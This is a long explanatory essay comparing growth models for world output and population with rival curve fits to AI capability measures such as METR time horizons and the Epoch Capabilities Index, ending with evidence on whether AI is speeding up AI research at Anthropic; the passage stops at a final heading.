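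World population growth became hyperbolic only around 1700, according to the physicist Victor Yakovenko's *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*. He refitted population with estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that it first grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,400 years, then gradually accelerated until it became hyperbolic.

### One hyperbola or a few growth modes

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer modeled economic history as a feedback between people and ideas. Each person has some chance of inventing something useful, so a larger population has more ideas. Ideas raise food output, and while most people live near subsistence, more food means more people. If research does not get harder, the population's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. Kremer found roughly this pattern in population estimates going back to one million BC, until the twentieth century,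 when richer families began to have fewer children. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another after the last ice age. Those with more land, and so presumably more people at the start, were more densely populated by 1500.

Roodman, working for the funder Open Philanthropy, modeled the value of world output instead of population and added random shocks, so that an event such as the Black Death affects all later years. Some of his simulated histories reach infinite output before 3000 BCE, and others still have not by 5000 CE. When the simulations start from actual output in 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063.

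Roodman treats the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model is incomplete, and his tests support that. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data and checked where the next figure fell in the range of forecasts. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile each time, so the nineteenth century grew much faster than the model predicted from earlier data. Since 1990, growth has been slower than predicted. His best-fitting curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which would take growth of about 11% a year from 2019, while world output has been growing by about 3% a year.

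The economist Robin Hanson prefers to model long-run growth as a series of exponentials. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted a sum of four exponentials to 54 estimates of world output over two million years, with an average error of 1.8%. The best hyperbola had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. However, the sum of four exponentials has eight adjustable numbers, so it would fit better than a hyperbola even if growth had been fairly smooth.

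Hanson's preferred growth model has three modes and lets each transition be sudden or gradual. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and would eventually double every 6.3 years under industry. If a fourth mode sped up as much as the earlier ones did, output would double in about two weeks. That projection extrapolates from two or three transitions. The model also has industry overtaking farming as the main driver of growth around 2020, which implies growth of 5% to 6% a year at that point, nearly twice the actual rate.

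In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argued that the early data cannot support a hyperbolic trend. He traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. The better archaeological records he examined were, if anything, weakly at odds with steady acceleration. He concluded that a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well.

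The apparent early acceleration in population growth is sensitive to errors in the estimates. One standard set puts the population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and every 1,130 years between then and 1500, so growth appears to accelerate. If the true figure for AD 1 was 50% higher, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,030 years, and growth slowed.

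One commenter on Garfinkel's essay accepts that the data between AD 1 and 1500 are unreliable but defends continuous acceleration, arguing that three exponentials need more parameters than one noisy hyperbola and fit the period after 1500, where the data are best, very badly. Discarding the medieval figures also removes some of the strongest evidence against acceleration, because they show slower growth than a hyperbola predicts.

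In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman added that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in exact proportion to output, which is k = 1 in the general growth equation. Roodman's own estimate of k is about 0.55. At that value, each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the last and output still becomes infinite at a finite date, so evidence against k = 1 is not evidence against hyperbolic growth.

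Neither side can settle the argument with ancient data, and recent growth does not follow the hyperbola. According to Open Philanthropy, output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900 with no sign of speeding up. In Kremer's model, growth accelerates because extra output leads to more people, who have more ideas. Extra output stopped leading to more people when families became smaller. Acceleration could resume if extra output led to more ideas in some other way, such as through AI systems that do research.

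## AI capability: rival curves fitted to the same data

Whether AI could restart accelerating growth depends partly on how fast AI is improving. Researchers have fitted straight lines, S-curves and hyperbolas to the same few years of measurements, and several of these curves fit the data about equally well. The measurements are uncertain too, because the best-known ones come from about two hundred tasks that are now almost too easy to measure the strongest models.

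### How METR derives a time horizon

To measure a model's time horizon, METR first needs to know how long each task takes people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and computer security to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. Where it has no reliable human times, it relies on estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

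p = σ(β·(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% time horizon, h·(1/4)^(1/β).

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% time horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. On this curve, the model has an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 37% chance of completing a 30-hour one.

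These percentages are averages over tasks that vary a great deal. When METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 12-hour time horizon also does not mean that the model works for 12 hours, because agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do.

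### From a seven-month doubling to a four-month one

In March 2025 Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR reported that the 50% time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. They predicted that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month.

METR revised its task suite in early 2026, raising the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time of the time horizon since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this figure reuses the old estimates for models released before 2023. For models released since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days to 131, and for those since 2024 it fell from 109 to 89. The time horizon grows about 3.6-fold a year with a doubling time of 196 days, 7-fold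 with 131 and 17-fold with 89.

Part of this apparent acceleration came from the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. This made the line steeper even though the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
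|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | Over 16 hours | No precise estimate |

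All but the last two rows predate a March 2026 correction that lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR had been using a statistical penalty that made every fitted curve slightly too shallow.

The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026), which also explains why it is so wide. To bracket a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and none of the tasks takes longer than 30 hours. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the revised suite had lengths based on how long people actually took.

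Reasonable changes to the analysis also change the estimated time horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that leaving out tasks with public descriptions and solutions cuts Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a few public research tasks. Fitting other curve shapes lowers the estimate by up to 35%. Allowing for errors in the task lengths might lower it by 25% to 40%, because the lengths of the tasks rated longest are probably overestimated.

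The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures on those make the whole curve shallower, which raises the 50% time horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its record. Most of METR's alternatives lower the recent estimates but stay within the published intervals.

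The next leading model went beyond the range of the test. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR stopped giving precise estimates above 16 hours and warned against extrapolating from them. METR added longer tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress remained exponential on tasks that a computer can check.

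*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post on the revision, expected the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the fast growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Developers had been rapidly increasing the computing they used for this training, and the post argues that they could not keep doing so once it made up a sizable part of their budgets.

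### Why the Epoch Capabilities Index rises in a straight line

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a second record, based on many benchmarks instead of one set of tasks. It relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. In a common version of the method, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

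p = σ(a·(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. This is almost the same as METR's formula, with ln h in place of θ and ln t in place of b. An ability score of this kind therefore behaves like the logarithm of a time horizon, which is why steady gains on the index go with exponential growth in the time horizon.

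The scale is defined so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Using data up to mid-2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. That trend covers reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. Among models without this training, the best score rose by 6 points a year.

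At about five points per doubling of the time horizon, a gain of 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. METR measured almost exactly the same doubling time, 131 days, for models since 2023. At 6 points a year, a doubling would take ten months.

The ECI is also less noisy. Claude Fable 5, the leader in June 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. At five points per doubling, the top of that range is about 2.4 times the bottom, whereas the top of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is 13 times the bottom. But the conversion rate comes from models that METR could measure, so the index can't be used to show that the rate still holds for stronger ones.

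### An S-curve that placed the slowdown in June 2025

Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the 15 models that had set records in METR's original data, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They put the inflection point on 6 June 2025. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for the best model of April 2025 and 109 minutes for the best model of July, so the curve must have been at about 100 minutes in June, halfway to a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes.

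The S-curve matched METR's estimates to within about 5 minutes on a typical model, while METR's exponential missed by about 18 minutes. This comparison favours the S-curve because Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the time horizon itself, whereas METR minimised the squared error in its logarithm. If a curve gave GPT-3.5 a time horizon of five minutes instead of about 30 seconds, that tenfold error would add only about 20 to the sum of squared errors, measured in minutes. A 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a time horizon of 173 minutes, would add about 300.

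A fit in raw minutes depends almost entirely on the last few models and gives little weight to most of the six years in which the exponential trend appeared. Only three of the 15 models came out after the supposed inflection point, and the upper end of each one's interval was four to five times the lower end. Ge and colleagues tested the curve only on the data they had used to fit it, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Their result is also consistent with the bias towards the present that Sandberg and colleagues found in logistic fits to early data.

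Later models soon passed the ceiling. METR published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint. That estimate alone could not refute the plateau, because its interval started at 110 minutes, below the ceiling. In February, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, about 3.6 times the ceiling. The new tasks raised GPT-5's score by 55%, but raising the ceiling by a similar amount would still put it at little more than five hours.

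Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which gives a reason for the S-shape:

h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d))

Here d is a model's release date, b is the ability of the underlying language model and r is the contribution of reasoning, which is included only for models trained to reason. Both b and r follow S-curves, scaled by γ₁ and γ₂. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for b and June 2026 for r. On this account, growth in the basic models was slowing just as reasoning arrived, so the two curves together looked like one continuous exponential.

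They proved a related result for a simplified version that multiplies several evenly spaced S-curves. The product at first grows exponentially at the sum of the curves' rates. Each time a curve levels off, its rate drops out of the sum, and growth ends when the last one levels off. On a logarithmic axis, the product's growth can therefore only slow down. It needs another S-curve to keep growing, so the forecast depends on whether anyone makes another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

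This second model stayed close to METR's seven-month trend until July 2026, then levelled off. METR's trend, continued from late 2025, would have reached about six hours by that July. The best models had already passed 12 hours that spring, so the seven-month exponential was also too low.

Ge and colleagues judged the S-curve version better than the exponential one partly because its squared error was 204, against 2,875. But their exponential version becomes METR's plain exponential when γ₂ is close to zero, and METR's curve had an error of only 340. The more flexible curve can have a much larger error only because they fitted it by a criterion other than this error, so the scores are little evidence of which shape is right.

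The paper presents the S-curves as a plausible alternative, not a forecast, and says that continued exponential growth is also plausible. It is right that growth may depend on new breakthroughs. Its weakness is the date, and Astral Codex Ten raised the same objection to S-curve arguments in general.

### Eight curves tested on later data

A better test is to fit each curve to the early data and see how well it predicts later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, it fitted eight curves to the data up to some date, predicted the next six months, recorded the errors, and repeated this with one more observation.

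The slowest-growing of the eight curves is a single straight line, which for time horizons means exponential growth. Another uses separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and a third uses a line that can change slope once. The other five bend upward, and the most extreme is a hyperbola.

Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures since 2023. On these, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, predicted best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely. The conclusion held when it counted only major releases or gave equal weight to each day instead of each model.

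WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line predicting best. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. The data also include only about a year of models from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a change in the trend.

The success of the two lines suggests that the pace changed once, as it did when electronics replaced mechanical calculators. If so, time horizons are growing exponentially again, only faster. But a forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn the second line, because no reasoning models existed yet. The test therefore shows only that the split describes past data well.

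The test was also poorly suited to finding a plateau. None of the eight curves levels off at a ceiling, and only those made of separate or broken lines could show a slowdown. The three measures that sped up also don't cover all of AI, since they consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

### Equal fits with forecasts years apart

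The post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed METR's revised data with a Bayesian model, which starts from assumptions about plausible values and updates them with the evidence. METR first estimates each AI model's time horizon and then fits a line through the estimates. The reanalysis estimated the time horizons and the trend together, and allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

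It fitted four curves to the growth of ability, which corresponds to the logarithm of the time horizon, as in METR's formula. All four fitted about equally well. The table shows when each curve predicts that the 50% time horizon will reach one month, and when it will reach 125 years. The AI Futures Project has linked the 125-year threshold to AI that can automate coding.

| Shape of ability over time | One month | 125 years | 95% range for 125 years |
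|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential time horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| S-curve with a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never | – |

Under the straight line, the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months (95% range 3.7 to 5.1). The power law can bend up or down, and the data favoured an upward bend, yet the S-curve fitted as well as the rest. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data did not change the starting assumption about that date. The ranges in the table are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

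Epoch AI's test could separate the curves better because it measured how well each one predicts later models, where a wrong trend produces much larger errors. The Bayesian comparison measured how well each curve predicts results left out from among the others, which mostly means filling gaps. The revised METR data also start at about the time the trend changed pace. Adding the older models produced a kink that no single smooth curve fitted well.

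The post also argued that METR's 80% time horizons were about ten times too long, because very hard tasks lower the average success rate at each length. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's figure was 42 minutes and the reanalysis gave about 5 minutes. People who work on METR's model replied that its curve already reflects the spread in difficulty, since it uses the results of all tasks at each length. The author withdrew the claim that METR's method describes only tasks of typical difficulty, but did not withdraw the lower estimates.

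A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and found 80% time horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis had counted errors in estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. The 80% time horizon therefore depends heavily on how the analyst treats those errors, though in the reanalysis the choice of treatment usually moved the forecast dates by only a year or two.

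### Human time as a measure of difficulty

All these curves assume that a task's length is a good measure of its difficulty for an AI. Gary Marcus called this premise flawed in *The latest AI scaling graph*, although he praised the care with which METR built its tasks. Opus 4.5's results show the problem. According to a comment on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, the model succeeded on a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours, but on about half of those that take four to sixteen. METR agrees that human time is a very imperfect proxy for difficulty and ranks it, along with the choice of tasks, among the largest sources of uncertainty.

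How much this distorts the trend depends on where the mismatch lies. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

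The leading models crossed this flat stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the rapid growth in those years probably reflects the scale. The scale cannot explain the growth from one hour to more than 12 over the following year. But the flat stretch is an example of the problem Lewis (2026) describes in *General capability*, that no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size.

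The results also depend on which people are tested. Nathan Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR describes its testers as skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average, but says that they probably take longer than someone who already knows the project. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* estimates the task length at which AI and people are equally reliable. If well-motivated people could do twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks, that length would be only 36 minutes for Opus 4.5, but the estimated date at which AI reaches human level would move only from early to late 2026.

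Witkin also objects that the tasks are unrealistic, citing METR's own list of differences from real work. A computer must be able to score every task, which rules out most that call for judgement. The agent does not interact with other people or agents, few tasks limit its resources, and few penalise mistakes. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their success rates dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. It also found exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting levels.

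The November 2026 update included tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models struggled with them.

### Real work at OpenAI and Google

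Since September 2026, AI companies have published figures on how often their agents succeed at their own researchers' tasks. In November, Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared these figures with the benchmark trend. At 80% success, agents handled tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Naam had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's measurements with the ECI gives time horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

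Naam concludes that the benchmark greatly exaggerates what AI can do in practice and that the gap is widening. Much of the gap comes from how METR defines task length. It uses the time taken by people new to a project, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would leave gaps of about threefold and fourfold. Naam accepts that the forecasters knew of this difference but considers the remaining gap too large to ignore.

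The claim that the gap is widening matters more for the shape of the trend, because a constant ratio would leave the doubling time unchanged. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026 the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Applying METR's formula to the middle of each range gives a 50% time horizon of roughly 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. At that rate the horizon doubles about every five months, close to the recent pace in METR's data.

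The same calculation puts the 80% time horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. This supports Naam, who bases his case on the 80% figures, and matches his October estimate. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones, so β fell. The growth rate in real work therefore depends on the reliability one requires. METR's published trends at 50% and 80% are much closer to each other, which suggests its cleaner tasks miss some of the failures that occur in practice.

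The calculation uses two points per month, and the 80% figures are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than the two-hour ones they are based on. Researchers also choose which tasks to give an agent, so if they choose harder ones as the agents improve, success rates will understate the progress. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so a change in the mix of work could move the average even if the models stayed the same.

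Google has published figures for only one period, so nobody can calculate a trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns the speed of research as a whole, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. OpenAI's seven months of figures cover less than one and a half doublings of the 50% time horizon, too few to distinguish an exponential from any of the rival curves.

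## Whether AI research is now speeding itself up

Several curves fitted to AI capability bend upward. The usual reason for expecting this is that AI systems are starting to do the research that improves them. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, growth could keep accelerating without another breakthrough as large as reasoning. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled and that AI was probably the main cause. Five days later the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland belongs, brought its main forecast forward by as much as three years.

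### When feedback makes growth faster than exponential

Economists often describe research with the equation

dA/dt = R^λ·A^φ

where A is the level of technology, here the quality of AI software, and R is the research effort. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent φ equals 1 − β, where β is Bloom and colleagues' measure of how quickly percentage gains get harder, so φ was below 1 in the fields they studied.

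While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire them and equip them. If R grows at a steady rate g, A settles into exponential growth at the rate λg/(1 − φ). The situation changes once AI can do the work. Software that needs half the computation lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R becomes proportional to A. Leaving out constants, the equation is then

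dA/dt = A^(λ+φ)

This is the general growth equation dx/dt = a·x^(1+k) with k = λ + φ − 1, so growth is superexponential when λ + φ is above 1, exponential when it equals 1 and slower than exponential when it is below 1. The table shows how much small differences in λ + φ affect the growth of software whose first doubling takes six months.

| λ + φ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold improvement |
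|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 10 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 2.9 years |

In the last row, A would reach infinity after 3.9 years, so some limit would have to stop the process before then.

A feedback loop alone therefore does not produce an explosion. Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, uses the term "weak recursion" in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* for a technology that is a key input to its own production. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, but the cost of computing has not fallen at an ever-increasing rate.

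If a field's technology (A) and research effort (R) have both grown exponentially, researchers can estimate which side of the threshold it is on. The growth rate of A divided by that of R equals λ/(1 − φ), which is above 1 exactly when λ + φ is above 1. This ratio is about 5 for chip density from 1971 to 2014 and about a third for the whole US economy. For AI, the ratio depends on how fast research effort has grown. If software efficiency triples every year, the ratio is 0.8 when research effort quadruples every year and 1.6 when it doubles.

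Published estimates are just as divided. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of progress. More capable models can take over a larger share of research tasks, and more efficient models do more work per unit of computing on those they already do. With computing power and human staff held fixed, the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research sustains itself only if each kind of progress is fast enough on its own. If a tenth of the tasks always required people, those people would eventually limit the pace of research. Even if AI could do every task, the number of AI researchers would not grow unless efficiency improved.

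Tadepalli finds that capability is probably improving fast enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, while efficiency is on a "knife-edge". The acceleration occurs in 49% of the simulations. Uncertainty about efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty over the outcome, more than all the other parameters combined. Estimates of how long training efficiency takes to double range widely, from 5 months to 20.

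Others are more sceptical. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of AI improving itself and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. But this only implies that φ is below 1. To rule out acceleration, we would have to show that ideas are getting harder to find fast enough to outweigh the extra research effort, so that 1 − φ exceeds λ. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, also expects diminishing returns, with each increase in AI capability giving a smaller speed-up than the last, and concludes that an explosion is not imminent.

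### How scarce computing power could cap the loop

In the simple equation, research effort consists only of thinking. But AI researchers also have to train models to test their ideas, and a fixed number of chips limits how many experiments a company can run, however many ideas its AI systems produce.

Forethought, a research organisation, examined this objection and a related one, that training each new generation of models can take months. It concluded that both would slow progress but might not prevent an explosion. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so the same chips could run more experiments as A rises. This works best if small experiments are informative. The switch to transformers suggests they may not always be, because much of the transformer's advantage appeared only at large scale.

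Forecasts of AI progress usually handle the problem by assuming that extra labour has diminishing returns when computing power does not grow with it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written several months before METR's assessment, Todd cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who estimated that AI had made researchers about 1.6 times as productive. Because progress also needs computing power, Todd reckoned that this would make it only about 1.2 times as fast.

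Those two numbers imply that the pace of progress rises as labour to the power of about 0.4. With computing power fixed, this 0.4 replaces λ, and growth accelerates only if φ is above 0.6, which means that each doubling of A must reduce the percentage growth from a given effort by less than about a quarter. Chip research would meet that condition, but the economy as a whole would fall far short of it. If AI labour could not substitute for experiments at all, the loop would stop accelerating once every chip was in use, whatever the value of φ.

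By the same exponent, AI would have to make researchers about four times as productive to make progress 1.7 times as fast. Doubling their productivity would make progress about 1.3 times as fast. Kwa (2026) estimated productivity from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, then under every model Kwa tried, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

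### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI has sped up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

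The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On an index of this kind, that means the time horizon now doubles in about half the time.

Overall, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, on tasks with clear specifications. It would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Possible reasons for the lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low and that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

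The result also depends on models that outsiders cannot test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. An earlier analysis, which Anthropic published with Haiku 5.5, left out the newest models and gave a factor of 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looks only at public models can still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace has otherwise stayed the same.

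METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Its evidence for the cause is weaker than its evidence for the acceleration itself:

- METR is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster, which removes the most obvious alternative explanation.
- Staff reported that AI helped them a great deal, mostly as an assistant. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.
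- METR found no serious bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it saw more data, and it is not confident in the conclusion.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. With an exponent of 0.4, a 12-fold gain in productivity would make progress about 2.7 times as fast, which is more than METR measured. Either the staff overestimate their gains, as programmers did in an earlier METR study that Todd cites, or computing power limits progress more than the exponent implies.

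METR also thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, when the index first began to rise faster. It says its estimate could be too high, for example because the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low, because further automation may already be speeding up the work again.

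Outsiders cannot check the central judgement about the cause, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its estimates of algorithmic progress. METR had agreed that Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could help rivals go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions and wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research.

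Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also reports a worry that METR cannot act as an independent check while its access depends on Anthropic's goodwill. This dependence would normally give METR a reason to be gentle with the company. But according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration, an unwelcome finding for a company under pressure to slow down.

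### The explanation by rising inputs

Faster progress could also come from more spending. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. This spending has grown fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Ball reports that some critics of METR's assessment made this point, noting that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

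Garicano and Imas argue along the same lines. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. The trend in cost depends on the unit, however. The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year on the ECI, so a company whose spending grows fourfold a year pays four times as much for each point as it did a year before. But 14 points correspond to a sevenfold increase in the time horizon, so the cost per hour of time horizon falls by more than 40% a year. The feedback condition needs a measure of A that is proportional to the amount of research AI can do, and nobody has shown that either unit is such a measure.

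Rising budgets also explain growth more easily than acceleration. In the research equation, inputs that grow at a constant rate eventually produce progress at a constant rate, so for progress to speed up, the inputs must start to grow faster. METR ruled this out for training compute, but not for every other input, such as the computing power used for experiments or to run AI agents for staff. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

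Todd suggests two ways an input-driven company could speed up for a while. The first is to make one unusually large increase in training compute, which brings forward progress that would have come later. Mythos cost customers about five times as much as the model before it, which suggests it was about five times as large. METR's finding on training compute is evidence against such an increase as an explanation for the whole year.

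The other possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. It had been behind on the ECI, and a company in that position can move faster than the leaders by adopting methods that others have already found. Todd saw a similar pattern in revenue. Anthropic's was growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so growth in total revenue sped up as Anthropic's share rose, without either company's own growth rate having to change. METR's factor of 1.4 for all developers fits this account better than its factor of 1.9 for Anthropic alone. Catching up cannot easily explain the gains from the unreleased models, which Anthropic trained after it had reached the front.

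### What a slowdown in computing would do

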